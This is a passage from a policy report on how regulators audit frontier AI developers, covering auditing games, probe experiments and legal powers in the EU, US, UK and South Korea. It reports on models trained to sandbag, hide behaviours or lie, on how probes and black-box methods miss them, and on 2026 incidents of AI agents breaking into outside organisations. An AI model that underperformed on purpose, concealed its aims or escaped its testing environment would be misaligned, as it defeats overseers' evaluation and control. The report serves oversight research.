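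In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes, which are small detectors trained on a model's activations. They classified only one of the five models correctly, missing a sandbagger and accusing all three honest models. The black-box methods failed because the red team had trained the sandbaggers to imitate a weaker model. The probes did better, correctly identifying one sandbagger, but the honest models' odd habits also triggered them. In the second phase, the team had another 80 hours and permission to fine-tune the models. They classified two of the five correctly, still worse than guessing.

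In this game, fine-tuning on a single correct example from the test brought every sandbagging model to its full ability. Some honest models also improved, so the method was poor at identifying which models were sandbagging. But a government assessing how dangerous a model is needs to measure its full ability, and doesn't necessarily need to know whether the model was hiding anything. Taylor and colleagues warn that their artificially trained sandbaggers may be easier to restore to full ability than a model that underperforms without being deliberately trained to.

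The best evidence against insisting on white-box access comes from *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), which built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or quietly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. An AI agent then investigated each model with various tools. With ordinary chat alone, the agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool was a black-box one that raised this to 58.0% by having a second AI model write many varied openings for the target model to continue. White-box tools helped with some models (an average of 46.9% against 40.2% for chat) but made the agent slightly worse on models given tougher training against confessing. On the hardest group, no tool added more than 2.1 percentage points.

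These results are largely consistent with the earlier game, for two reasons. None of the tools searched the training data, which had been important to winning in 2025. And the successful "black-box" tools had the model continue raw text or wrote the first words of its answer for it, which many public chat products don't allow. The study does undermine the assumption that deeper access by itself leads to better findings. The agent often ignored useful tools, followed false leads, or saw the right clue and drew the wrong conclusion from it. A regulator that has the weights but nobody who can interpret them could do worse than a skilled team that can only chat with the model.

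### How many queries is a hidden layer worth?

Goyal and colleagues asked whether an auditor can make up for a lack of internal access with other resources. They varied three resources: access, data and compute. Access means how many of the model's layers the auditor can read. (A model processes each input through a series of layers, and those between input and output are called "hidden".) Data means how many queries or transcripts the auditor has. Compute here means the size of the auditor's own detector, counted in parameters, rather than the number of chips.

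The method needs models for which the researcher already knows the right answer. The researcher trains a probe to give that answer from whatever the auditor is allowed to see, then scores it on cases left out of its training. The researcher repeats this for every combination of the three resources: access (*ℓ*), number of queries (*n*) and probe size (*p*). If several probe designs are available, the researcher keeps the best score for each combination, *P*(*ℓ*, *n*, *p*).

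A level curve joins all the combinations of access that give an auditor the same score, like a contour line on a map. Suppose an auditor scores the same with 100 queries and access to one hidden layer as with 2,000 queries and no hidden layers. Both combinations lie on the same curve, and access to the layer replaces 1,900 queries. If the curve runs parallel to the query axis, extra queries don't change the score, so no number of them can replace access to the layer.

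#### Fairness gaps

The first experiment used 1,650 small classifiers, which are programs that sort cases into two classes. The probe had to estimate each one's fairness gap, the difference between its average predictions for two groups:

Δ = |E[*f*(*x*) | group 1] − E[*f*(*x*) | group 0]|

If a lender's model approves 60% of one group and 45% of the other, the gap in approval rates is 0.15. The probe received 4 to 100 queries with the model's answers. With reasonably large probes, using many queries instead of few cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. A larger probe cut it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries, but more access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is a property of the model's outputs, which the auditor can already see.

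#### Substituted answers

The second experiment, with 1,500 small classifiers, simulated a dishonest developer. The auditor sends a query, and the developer returns the model's answer to a different input, chosen so that the class is wrong but the model's confidence looks normal. Goyal and colleagues measured how well the probe detected these swaps by AUROC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen swapped answer a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

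When given only the model's prediction, the probe scored about 0.50, regardless of its size or the number of queries. Adding the model's raw score for each answer raised the average by 0.08. The hidden layer nearest the output added another 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input 0.05. The resulting average was only about 0.69, though it includes probes with very little data. More queries helped once the probe had access to the model's internals, but beyond about 100 per model they added little.

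A real auditor has some options that the probe lacked, such as asking the same questions through an ordinary customer account and comparing the answers. But this comparison only works for a model already on sale.

#### Lies

For the third experiment, Goyal and colleagues used four large language models with published weights: Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B (the numbers are billions of parameters). Each model had judged simple statements true or false, sometimes under instructions to deceive. The probe saw the question and the reply, without the instructions, and had to decide whether the reply was a lie. These are the average scores for the largest probe:

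| What the auditor could see | 100 transcripts | 560 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply text only | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Text and output probabilities | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| The above and the hidden layer nearest the output | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| The above and five deeper layers | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

Access to one hidden layer and 100 transcripts gave better results than 3,000 transcripts without the layer, and access to deeper layers added very little. Making the probe 25 times larger improved results by at most 0.035.

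The value of hidden-layer access relative to more transcripts varied a lot between models, however. On Qwen, 100 transcripts with one hidden layer scored 0.98, while 3,000 transcripts with only text and probabilities scored 0.88. On Gemma, both scored 0.93. On Mistral, the larger set without the hidden layer scored higher, at 0.88 against 0.85. A regulator that based its access rules on tests of one company's model could easily get them wrong for another's.

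The probes also did much worse on kinds of lies they hadn't trained on. Goyal and colleagues tried three:

- denying knowledge of an answer to a user who had stated a harmful purpose
- giving such a user a different answer from the one the model gives in neutral conditions
- claiming the opposite of the model's usual description of itself

With full access and all the data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On the deliberately changed answers, detection of Llama's and Mistral's lies was no better than chance. Probes that could read hidden layers tended to do slightly worse with more transcripts, perhaps because they had learned to recognise the original instruction to deceive rather than lying in general. The 0.99 is therefore weak evidence that an auditor could detect a kind of deception that nobody has labelled yet.

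#### What the probes leave out

The biggest limitation of these experiments is that they use small trained probes in place of auditors. A probe can't follow a hunch, choose its next question based on the last answer, or read an email. Goyal and colleagues therefore treat the probes' scores as a lower limit on what an auditor could achieve with the same resources. But the probes also had an advantage, because they were trained on examples already labelled as honest or dishonest, and a real auditor seldom has 3,000 labelled lies from the model in question.

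The classifiers in the first two experiments were also tiny, with five inputs and three hidden layers. Even at the top level of access, the auditor could only read activations. It could not fine-tune the model or search its training data, the two things that helped most in the auditing games. The finding of diminishing returns concerns reading more layers, so a company that cited it as a reason to withhold its weights or training data would be applying it beyond what was tested.

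### Why companies resist deep access

Black-box access, which limits auditors to querying a model, carries some of the same risks as deeper access. Goyal and colleagues and Charnock and colleagues report objections that deep access would expose trade secrets and private information, that it would make the weights easier to steal, and that auditors might leak what they learned. Each objection has some truth in it, and together they form an argument for limiting auditors to queries. But outsiders have used ordinary queries to infer features of a model's design, extract training data and train cheaper imitations.

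Giving auditors access can expose trade secrets. Training methods are valuable, and even output probabilities can reveal a model's size and parts of its design. The usual remedy is to let auditors read the material on the company's premises. Casper and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency similarly employs more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear sites in person. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive items to only part of the team, or having an AI system summarise them. On-site work takes more of the auditor's time, is less flexible, and makes it hard for colleagues elsewhere to check the evidence. It doesn't guarantee full access either. METR's researchers investigated the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI's offices but couldn't query the main model involved. A summary is even more limiting, because the auditor can't see what it left out.

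Logs contain customers' conversations, and training data contains personal information. To protect privacy, the company can run the auditor's queries itself. Casper and colleagues describe a version where auditors write their tests on a mock model and mock data, then send them to the company to run on the real ones. The auditor never sees a customer's name, but has to know in advance what to look for and can't browse the records and notice something odd. The company also reports the results, and the experiment with substituted answers gives a sense of how hard it can be to detect a false one, so this arrangement suits an audit where the company's honesty isn't in doubt.

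**Theft of the weights** is the companies' strongest point, because the public would bear some of the harm from a stolen model. Secure remote access addresses much of this concern by keeping the weights on the company's servers while the auditor runs analyses through a controlled connection. Companies already do something like this commercially. OpenAI, for example, let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 without giving them its weights. But there is no clear boundary between analysing a model and copying it. A small subset of the weights is probably harmless to share, but some combinations of weights and activations could let someone reconstruct the rest. The company will therefore want to refuse some requests, and settling these disputes will delay the auditor. More advanced tools, such as secure enclaves (protected hardware for computing on confidential data), are still cumbersome. Charnock and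 colleagues say these tools need to become more efficient before anyone can rely on them at scale.

Someone who audits three developers may accidentally carry know-how from one to another. Confidentiality duties, accounts that expire and records of every file an auditor opens all reduce this risk. Casper and colleagues add that developers' own employees may be the bigger danger, since developers regularly try to hire each other's researchers. But a strict duty of confidentiality could stop a public body that finds the same flaw at two companies from warning a third, and splitting the material among several people means that nobody sees all of it. A government auditor has no rival model to sell, which should reassure companies somewhat, but one office that held several developers' secrets would attract spies.

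These objections seem to justify placing conditions on deep access more than refusing it. Charnock and colleagues go further and suggest that the benefits to companies may outweigh the burdens, since companies often undergo outside assessments that no law requires. But companies that volunteer can choose the access they are comfortable with, so their willingness is weak evidence of how burdensome deeper access would be. The safeguards also take up company staff's time, and much of the evidence for them comes from other industries.

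### When a company offers queries instead

A company might refuse a public body's request to read a model's activations but offer a million extra queries instead. The offer has some value, because query limits can leave an evaluator with too few results to be statistically meaningful. Whether the body should accept depends on what it wants to know.

An auditor that wants to measure how often something happens, such as how often the model rejects qualified applicants from one group, should probably choose queries over activations. The fairness experiment suggests that activations would add little. The same applies to measuring the rate of an ordinary fault that the model is unlikely to conceal, as long as the test resembles real use.

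If an auditor doubts that the answers it receives come from the model under audit, sending more queries to the same source is almost useless, because even millions of clean answers could have come from a model the company swapped in. The auditor should ask to run the model itself, or to have someone it trusts watch the company run it.

Suspected deception is a harder case. The experiments with lies support asking for activations, but perhaps fewer than the body first planned to request. Most of the gain came from the layer nearest the output, and a company that won't open the whole model might let auditors read just that layer through a secure connection. The body could offer to accept fewer queries in return. It should test the arrangement on the model in question first, because the four models differed so much. It also shouldn't assume that a detector for one kind of lie will catch another.

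To find hidden abilities, the body should ask for access to fine-tune the model. A company can provide this remotely without releasing the weights, and in the UK institute's game, fine-tuning on a single correct example worked where 160 hours of reading, prompting and probing had failed. The 2025 game suggests that, to find hidden aims, the body should ask for the training data, which the company may guard more closely than anything else. If the body can't see the data, it could ask the company to search it, though this has the same drawbacks as other company-run queries.

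The body needs documents and interviews to find out whether managers knew about a fault before release, and no number of queries can replace them. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to disclose what access they had, because nobody can interpret a result without knowing that. If the body does accept the million queries, it should state in its report what it asked for and didn't get.

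## Legal powers to demand evidence

If a company refuses to give a public body anything beyond extra queries, the body's legal powers determine whether it has to accept that. Legislatures have given overseers in other industries powers ranging from sending a letter that the company can ignore to ordering its product off the market. The table lists these powers roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Power | What it is for | How a company can still frustrate it |
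|---|---|---|
| Request | Getting information quickly from a company that is willing to help | Declining, or answering only the easy parts |
| Binding information demand | Getting particular documents, logs or answers by a deadline | Reading the question narrowly |
| Duty to preserve records | Keeping evidence in existence until someone can examine it | Never making the record in the first place |
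| Interview under oath | Learning why people made a decision, with lying a crime | Witnesses who don't remember |
| Entry and inspection | Seeing files and equipment before anyone can tidy them | Keeping the evidence on servers elsewhere |
| Compelled model access | Running or examining the model instead of reading about it | Supplying a slow or altered version |
| Order to restrict or withdraw | Stopping harm, if necessary before the investigation ends | Having already published the weights |
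| Fine | Making the other powers expensive to ignore | Paying it |

The power to fine comes last because it produces no evidence itself but helps enforce the other demands. A company will often refuse those demands if refusing carries no penalty.

A duty to preserve records costs companies little, but legislators can easily overlook it. Suppose a developer's software deletes AI agents' transcripts after 30 days, and an agency takes six weeks after an incident to draft a binding demand. The company can truthfully say it has no transcripts of the incident. The duty therefore has to start when the company learns of the incident, before any agency requests records.

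Powers of entry also depend on penalties for failing to cooperate, because inspectors inside a building may still need staff to log them in to the company's systems. The law firm Sorainen (2026) reports that the European Commission made an unannounced inspection of the online retailer Temu in Ireland in December 2025, under EU rules on foreign subsidies. The Commission's preliminary view is that Temu did not actively cooperate and failed to answer several requests for documents.

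### The EU AI Act's powers, article by article

The Commission has sole authority to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026) and does so through its AI Office. Articles 91 to 94 and Article 101 set out its powers (current text published by the Commission).

Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission may demand the documentation that developers must keep by law and any other information it needs to assess whether they comply. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose and set a deadline. A company's lawyers may write the answer, but the company remains responsible if the answer is wrong or misleading. The Act's scientific panel, a group of independent experts, can ask the Commission to send a request.

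Under Article 92, the AI Office may evaluate a model itself after consulting a board of member states' representatives. It may do this only if the information it got under Article 91 was not enough to judge compliance, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk (a risk of large-scale harm in the EU), for instance after a warning from the scientific panel. The Commission can appoint independent experts, including members of the panel, to carry out the evaluation. It may demand access to the model through an API (the connection that software uses to query a model) or by other technical means, including access to source code.

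*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed procedural rules. The Commission adopted it on 20 July, and according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, it entered into force on 10 August. It is much more specific than the EU code of practice, which leaves "appropriate" access undefined. The Commission can demand the weights, the source code, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to change the system's state while interacting with it. It can ask for everything the developer's own employees can use, and the rules don't limit it to that.

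Two smaller provisions deal with ways a company might weaken an evaluation without openly refusing it. The Commission can set a minimum speed and capacity for the connection, so a developer can't comply by providing a link too slow to run the tests. It can also order the developer to switch off any logging of the Commission's access, which makes it harder for the developer to learn the test questions. But the developer also loses its best record of what the evaluators did with its model, which matters if someone later leaks the model.

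The list of things the Commission can demand access to doesn't mention training data. Because the list is open-ended, the Commission could try to demand the data anyway, or it could try to get it under Article 91. A company that guards its training data closely would probably contest either attempt.

When choosing outside experts, the Commission must consider shared ownership or staff and any contract with an AI developer over at least the previous 12 months. A recent contract counts against an expert but does not automatically rule them out. The developer can object to the choice but cannot veto it.

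Under Article 93, the Commission may "request" that a company comply with its obligations, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A company that ignores such a request can be fined. Every measure must be necessary and appropriate. Somewhat oddly, a request to reduce a risk also requires an evaluation that has raised serious and substantiated concern, but the article sets no such condition for a request to withdraw a model. If a company offers to fix the problem, the Commission can make that offer binding and close the matter.

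The procedural rules also let the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. There must be an urgent risk of serious damage, and an infringement must seem likely at first sight. A company might well challenge this in court, because the Act authorised the Commission to write "detailed arrangements" and procedural safeguards, and a temporary sales ban looks more like a new power.

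Article 94 gives developers the procedural rights that EU product-safety law already gives manufacturers. The main one is a chance to be heard before the authority acts, except in an emergency. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* page reproduces the recital behind the article.

Under Article 101, the Commission may fine a company that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, withholds or falsifies information, refuses access to a model, or ignores a measure. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit applies only to companies with turnover below €500 million. For a company with turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase any fine.

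Before fining a company, the Commission must send it the preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. The company can see the documents behind the findings, and a few named outside lawyers and experts can usually read the whole file without redactions. The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. Each information request or demand for access restarts the five-year period, up to a total of ten years, not counting time spent in court.

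In April, CCIA Europe (2026), a trade association for technology companies, commented on the draft rules and asked for stronger defence rights, better protection of models and clearer governance. On model protection, the final rules require the Commission to assess an expert's security arrangements before appointing them, but don't set a minimum standard.

The EU has some of the strongest powers in the full range but lacks several intermediate ones. Articles 91 to 94 of the AI Act contain no power to question employees under oath, no right to enter a developer's offices, and no express duty to preserve transcripts after an incident. These omissions were avoidable, since the Commission can interview people and inspect premises under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms. If the AI Office wanted to know why a manager had overruled a warning, it could demand the emails,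 but it would have to rely on the company's written account of anything said in a meeting.

### The first requests

From 2 August 2026, the European Commission had the power to compel answers. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical dialogues with developers as the Commission's "first tool of choice" and keeps the formal powers for cases where talking isn't enough. The Commission had already held such dialogues for a year when it gained those powers.

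Three weeks later the Commission sent its first formal requests. Press accounts disagree about the date and the number, but the Commission's own statements resolve most of the confusion. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in an interview for Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, published on 26 August, that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week. This fits the date of 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, who runs a firm that represents AI developers in the EU. It rules out 1 September, the date in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026). That date may come from reports published that day, such as Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026).

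Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported that the EU had sent requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. According to Virkkunen, more than 30 companies got questions about copyright, mostly because they had published too little about their training data or had not answered informal letters. Only some developers of the most advanced models got questions about security, because the AI Office was already in close contact with the others. The total therefore does not measure how many companies' safety practices the EU was examining.

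The security questions covered how developers stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model, how much access outside evaluators get, what developers do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Mätzler notes that the document was titled "Simple request for information", which in EU competition law means a first request that a company may decline to answer but may not answer falsely. Euractiv describes a similar sequence under the AI Act, in which a company that doesn't reply risks a fine only after the Commission sends another request.

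In October the Commission linked its requests more closely to the summer's incidents. On 9 October it convened its scientific panel for a special meeting on models escaping control. Virkkunen told the panel that the Commission had sent its first requests to developers of the most advanced models around the world and had asked, among other things, whether models ran in environments that they couldn't break out of. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports these remarks and a speech in Dublin on 14 October, in which Virkkunen again described the requests without naming any company.

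The companies' names come from press reports. *KI-Angriffe* (2026), by the German news agency dpa-AFX, named OpenAI and Anthropic on 9 October, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described both as under investigation five days later. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report, the cases concern OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies had volunteered documents, which the AI Office found insufficient. Neither the speeches nor these reports establish whether the requests to the two companies were part of the August batch or came later.

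An overseer is supposed to use a compulsory power this way, after a voluntary request has produced less than it needs. This is also an early step. None of these accounts mentions a demand for access to a model, which would let the AI Office reproduce an incident itself.

### Does the Act cover a model that nobody has released?

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during testing. Lawyers cited by Constantin argue that the AI Act's research exemption puts such testing outside the Commission's powers.

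Their case rests on two parts of the Act. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development of AI models before a company places them on the market. The definition of "provider", quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 91*, covers someone who develops a model and places it on the market. A company that is still testing a model hasn't yet placed it on the market. The exemption also has a sensible purpose, since legislators didn't want compliance work to keep researchers from running experiments.

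The argument for the Commission starts with the duties of developers whose models pose systemic risks. Article 55 requires them to assess and reduce risks that may come from a model's development, sale or use, and they must also notify the Commission once they know they are developing such a model. Both duties would make little sense if the Act didn't apply before release. The exemption also doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. An agent that breaks into another company's live servers is acting in the real world, although a court might decide that the phrase applies only to tests the developer meant to run there.

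The Commission can also cite its 2025 guidelines, under which a model's life starts with its first large training run and later versions built on that run count as the same model. An unreleased version of a model already on sale would then be part of that model, not a new product still in the laboratory. But the guidelines don't bind the Court of Justice, and the argument doesn't apply to a model trained from scratch.

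Whether the Commission can act on an incident involving an unreleased model probably depends on which power it uses. OpenAI and Anthropic already sell other models in the EU, so they are providers whatever the status of the model in the incident. Article 91 allows the Commission to ask them for any information it needs to assess their compliance, and the way a company contains its experiments is some evidence of how well it manages risk generally. An information request would therefore be fairly easy to defend, but a fine for the incident itself would be much harder. An order to withdraw the model would have no effect, because it has not been released. A company that trained a powerful model and used it only internally, without selling anything in the EU, might not be subject to any of these powers.

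### The United States

The main federal testing arrangements in the United States are voluntary. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, however, required developers to report large training runs and the results of safety tests. It used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial supplies. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Other federal powers still apply to AI companies, but Congress wrote them for different purposes. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, can order companies to file special reports. In September 2025 it sent such orders to seven companies, including OpenAI, about chatbots that act as companions for children and teenagers. The commission could presumably also order reports about an AI agent that harmed consumers. It is less clear whether it could do so for a break-in at another technology company that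 involved no consumers.

#### State laws

California's SB 53 requires the largest frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework. They must also summarize for the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The law forbids materially false statements about such risks and protects employees who report dangers. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. SB 53 does not give any state official the right to run a developer's model or inspect its offices. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required yearly independent audits, but Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

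These publication duties still help investigators because they let the attorney general enforce a developer's own safety policy, which the developer might otherwise be able to ignore without breaking the law. A suspected breach of the policy also gives the state a reason to demand internal records.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Hochul signed in December 2025, would originally have forbidden the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments that the governor negotiated replaced most of the act with duties similar to California's. They also added an oversight office, which California lacks, inside the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. The office can make rules and must publish annual reports. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The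 duties start on 1 January 2027. The department's experience examining firms' books on site could be useful, but the act relies mostly on what companies file.

A state can demand evidence from an AI company without having an AI law. Alabama has subpoenaed OpenAI, and most states let their attorneys general demand documents before filing a lawsuit if they suspect a breach of consumer protection or other state law. These demands can cover emails and transcripts that a company would never put in a safety report. But the state has to connect its questions to a possible violation, the company can ask a judge to narrow them, and the attorney general's office may have nobody who can interpret 300,000 transcripts.

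Congress can also investigate, and Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, has opened one such inquiry. A letter from one senator has no legal force, though companies often answer to avoid bad publicity. Refusing becomes risky once a committee issues a subpoena, but Congress still has to go to court or ask prosecutors to enforce it. Congressional investigators can question executives under oath, which the EU's AI Office cannot, but they have no ongoing programme of checks and tend to drop an issue when public attention shifts.

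#### The bills before Congress

Three proposals, none of which has passed, would give the federal government much stronger powers. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) compares Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They would not override stronger state laws.

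The MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act differ most in what happens when the government does nothing. Under the MONITOR Act, a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model, so a slow or understaffed regulator would delay the release. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company could release its model unless the regulator intervened, so delay would favour the company. The FRONTIER Act also sets no binding federal safety standards, which could make a decision to block a model harder to defend in court because the government could not cite such a standard that the company had failed to meet.

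The SAFE AI Act would do the most about unreleased models. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. An approval rule that applied only at release would have come too late for the incidents of July 2026, but an evaluator inside the company might have had a chance to anticipate them. However, most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start, so if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would begin in the summer of 2028.

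Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a fourth bill on 24 September. Mills reports that it would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department and allow penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. Daily penalties discourage stalling because each day of delay adds to the total, but the amount may still be too low for large companies. At the maximum rate, one violation would cost $15 million after 60 days, which is a lot for a start-up. It would take more than six years to reach $600 million, roughly the EU's maximum for a company with a turnover of €20 billion.

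### Britain and South Korea

The UK AI Security Institute can request evidence but cannot compel developers to provide it or penalise those that refuse. Some other British public bodies have compulsory powers. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, can demand documents and inspect premises, and a 2025 act let it require people to attend interviews. It could use these powers if an AI agent exposed personal data, but it would be investigating breaches of data protection law, and an agent can do a great deal of damage without committing one. The police can investigate hacking, but the offence requires a person to have intended it, which is hard to show when nobody told the agent to attack anything.

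South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, gives the science ministry a power of entry that the EU's articles on general-purpose models lack. If the ministry suspects a breach of certain duties, or receives a complaint about one, it can demand materials and send officials to a company's offices to examine its records. These duties include managing the risks of models trained with very large amounts of computing power. The ministry can then order the company to stop or correct the breach.

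The penalties in South Korea's AI Basic Act are weak. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), which is negligible for a frontier developer, and the science ministry announced a grace period of at least a year before it would impose any fines. A company with Korean offices and a reputation to protect might still comply, but a foreign developer with only a local agent may have few records in the country for officials to inspect.

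### A permit that the company needs

Fines and subpoenas work slowly, partly because a company can keep operating while its lawyers argue. A regulator that issues permits is in a stronger position. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several of them had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, November 2026) reports that nobody was hurt, according to Waymo, and that the company then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. Its cars continued to run on city streets.

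California could impose the restriction without first proving in court that Waymo had done anything wrong. Waymo needed the state's permission to use those roads, so delay cost it money and gave it a strong reason to explain quickly what had happened and how it would fix it. The state could also limit the restriction to the place where the problem had occurred. A regulator that can only ban a product outright may hesitate to do so, especially if the product is usually safer than the alternative, as Waymo's own figures suggest.

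Regulators can also punish a company for withholding evidence by suspending its permits. In October 2023, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the permits of Cruise, another robotaxi company, after one of its cars hit a pedestrian and dragged her along the road. One of the department's reasons was that Cruise had not shown officials the part of the video that showed the dragging. Cruise disputed this account, but it soon stopped driverless operations everywhere and never fully recovered.

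Frontier developers in the United States don't need a comparable permit to train a model, use it internally or release it. The MONITOR Act would create one for release. Copying California's system fully would be harder, because robotaxi companies test their cars on public roads, where the state controls access from the start. AI developers test agents on their own computers and don't need a licence to connect them to the internet. A testing permit would therefore have to cover activity inside the company, perhaps only when it uses more than a certain amount of computing power.

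Permits have drawbacks as well. Regulators may become too cautious, because they get blamed for approving a dangerous model but few people notice when they delay a useful one. Large companies can handle the paperwork more easily than new ones. Permits also give a government leverage over things unrelated to safety, such as what a chatbot says about the president.

### Constitutional objections

American companies could challenge most of these powers under the Constitution. The challenges would probably affect how a law works more than whether Congress can pass one, but courts could strike down a badly drafted law.

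#### Searches

The Fourth Amendment protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that workplace safety inspectors need a warrant if the owner refuses to let them in. "Closely regulated" industries are an exception because their owners can expect inspections. But in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court noted that it had put only four industries in this category (liquor, guns, mining and car scrapyards) and refused to add hotels. Frontier AI is a poor candidate for the exception because it has been subject to very little regulation so far.

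Under *Barlow's*, inspectors can get a warrant without evidence of a crime if they have a reasonable inspection plan and apply it neutrally. A judge can grant the warrant without telling the company. Agencies can demand documents more easily. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Court allowed an agency to demand records simply to satisfy itself that a company was obeying the law, as long as the demand was relevant, reasonably specific and within the agency's authority. Under *Patel*, the company must usually have a chance to object to a neutral decision-maker. A law that included these steps would make investigations somewhat slower but should survive a court challenge.

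Compelled access to a model is less familiar. A court could treat it like a demand for a document or like a search of a building, perhaps depending on whether the company runs the tests or officials log in and examine the model themselves.

#### Speech

Companies also have a First Amendment right not to speak, which may be the more serious objection to laws that make them write about risk. The Supreme Court's *Zauderer* decision (1985) lets governments require businesses to disclose plain, uncontroversial facts about what they sell. The federal appeals court for California and other western states has refused to extend this to opinions. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), it blocked a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), it blocked a requirement to assess whether online services might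 expose children to harmful content, even though companies would have sent the assessments to the state, not the public.

A developer could argue that a report on its model's "catastrophic risk" is likewise an opinion on a disputed subject. President Trump's December 2025 executive order on state AI laws gives this argument some support by directing officials to identify state laws that compel disclosures in violation of the First Amendment. Defenders of the requirement can answer that both 2024 cases concerned lawful speech that the state wanted companies to police. They can add that whether a model can help someone attack a power grid is a question about a product's abilities. Investigators can also reduce the legal risk by asking for existing records, such as test results and transcripts, instead of asking the company to write an opinion, and they would usually prefer the records anyway.

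Requiring approval before release raises a harder First Amendment question. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code, and courts are very suspicious of laws that make people ask permission to speak. Supporters of licensing can reply that an agent that sends commands to other people's computers is more like a machine than a pamphlet. No court has settled how far either comparison applies to model weights, and the answer might differ between a company that sells access to a model and one that publishes the weights.

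#### Trade secrets and self-incrimination

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for property it takes, and in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can count as property. Monsanto had a claim for pesticide safety data it had submitted while the law promised confidentiality, but not for data it submitted when it knew that the government might disclose them. An AI regulator could therefore avoid most such claims by stating its disclosure rules in advance and keeping weights and training methods secret. This secrecy would limit the evidence it could publish, which would make its conclusions harder for outsiders to check.

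The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people from having to testify against themselves. Companies don't have this right and must hand over documents that incriminate them, but their employees can refuse to answer questions that might incriminate them personally. An engineer who disabled a safeguard may be the only person who knows why, and may also be the person most at risk of prosecution. Investigators can offer immunity, but this makes a later prosecution much harder.

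In *Orkem* (1989), the EU's Court of Justice held that the Commission can make a company supply facts and documents but can't make it admit that it broke the law. The AI Office can therefore ask OpenAI when staff first saw an alert and what they did next, but it can't require the company to say whether its response was negligent.

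## How a public body learns that an incident has happened

A public body can demand evidence only about an incident it has heard of. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, points out that the public learned of the year's incidents from independent researchers, government testers, AI companies and the firms that AI agents had broken into, rather than through reporting laws.

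### What makes an event reportable

A law that makes companies report incidents has to settle five things:

- whether harm must have occurred, or a hazard is enough
- how closely a model must be linked to the harm
- how severe the harm must be
- whether events in training, testing and internal use count, or only those involving released products
- how soon the company must report, and when the clock starts

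An event usually has to meet every condition for reporting, so one strict condition can exclude it. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) counts both harmful events and near misses as incidents, but many legal duties cover only harmful events.

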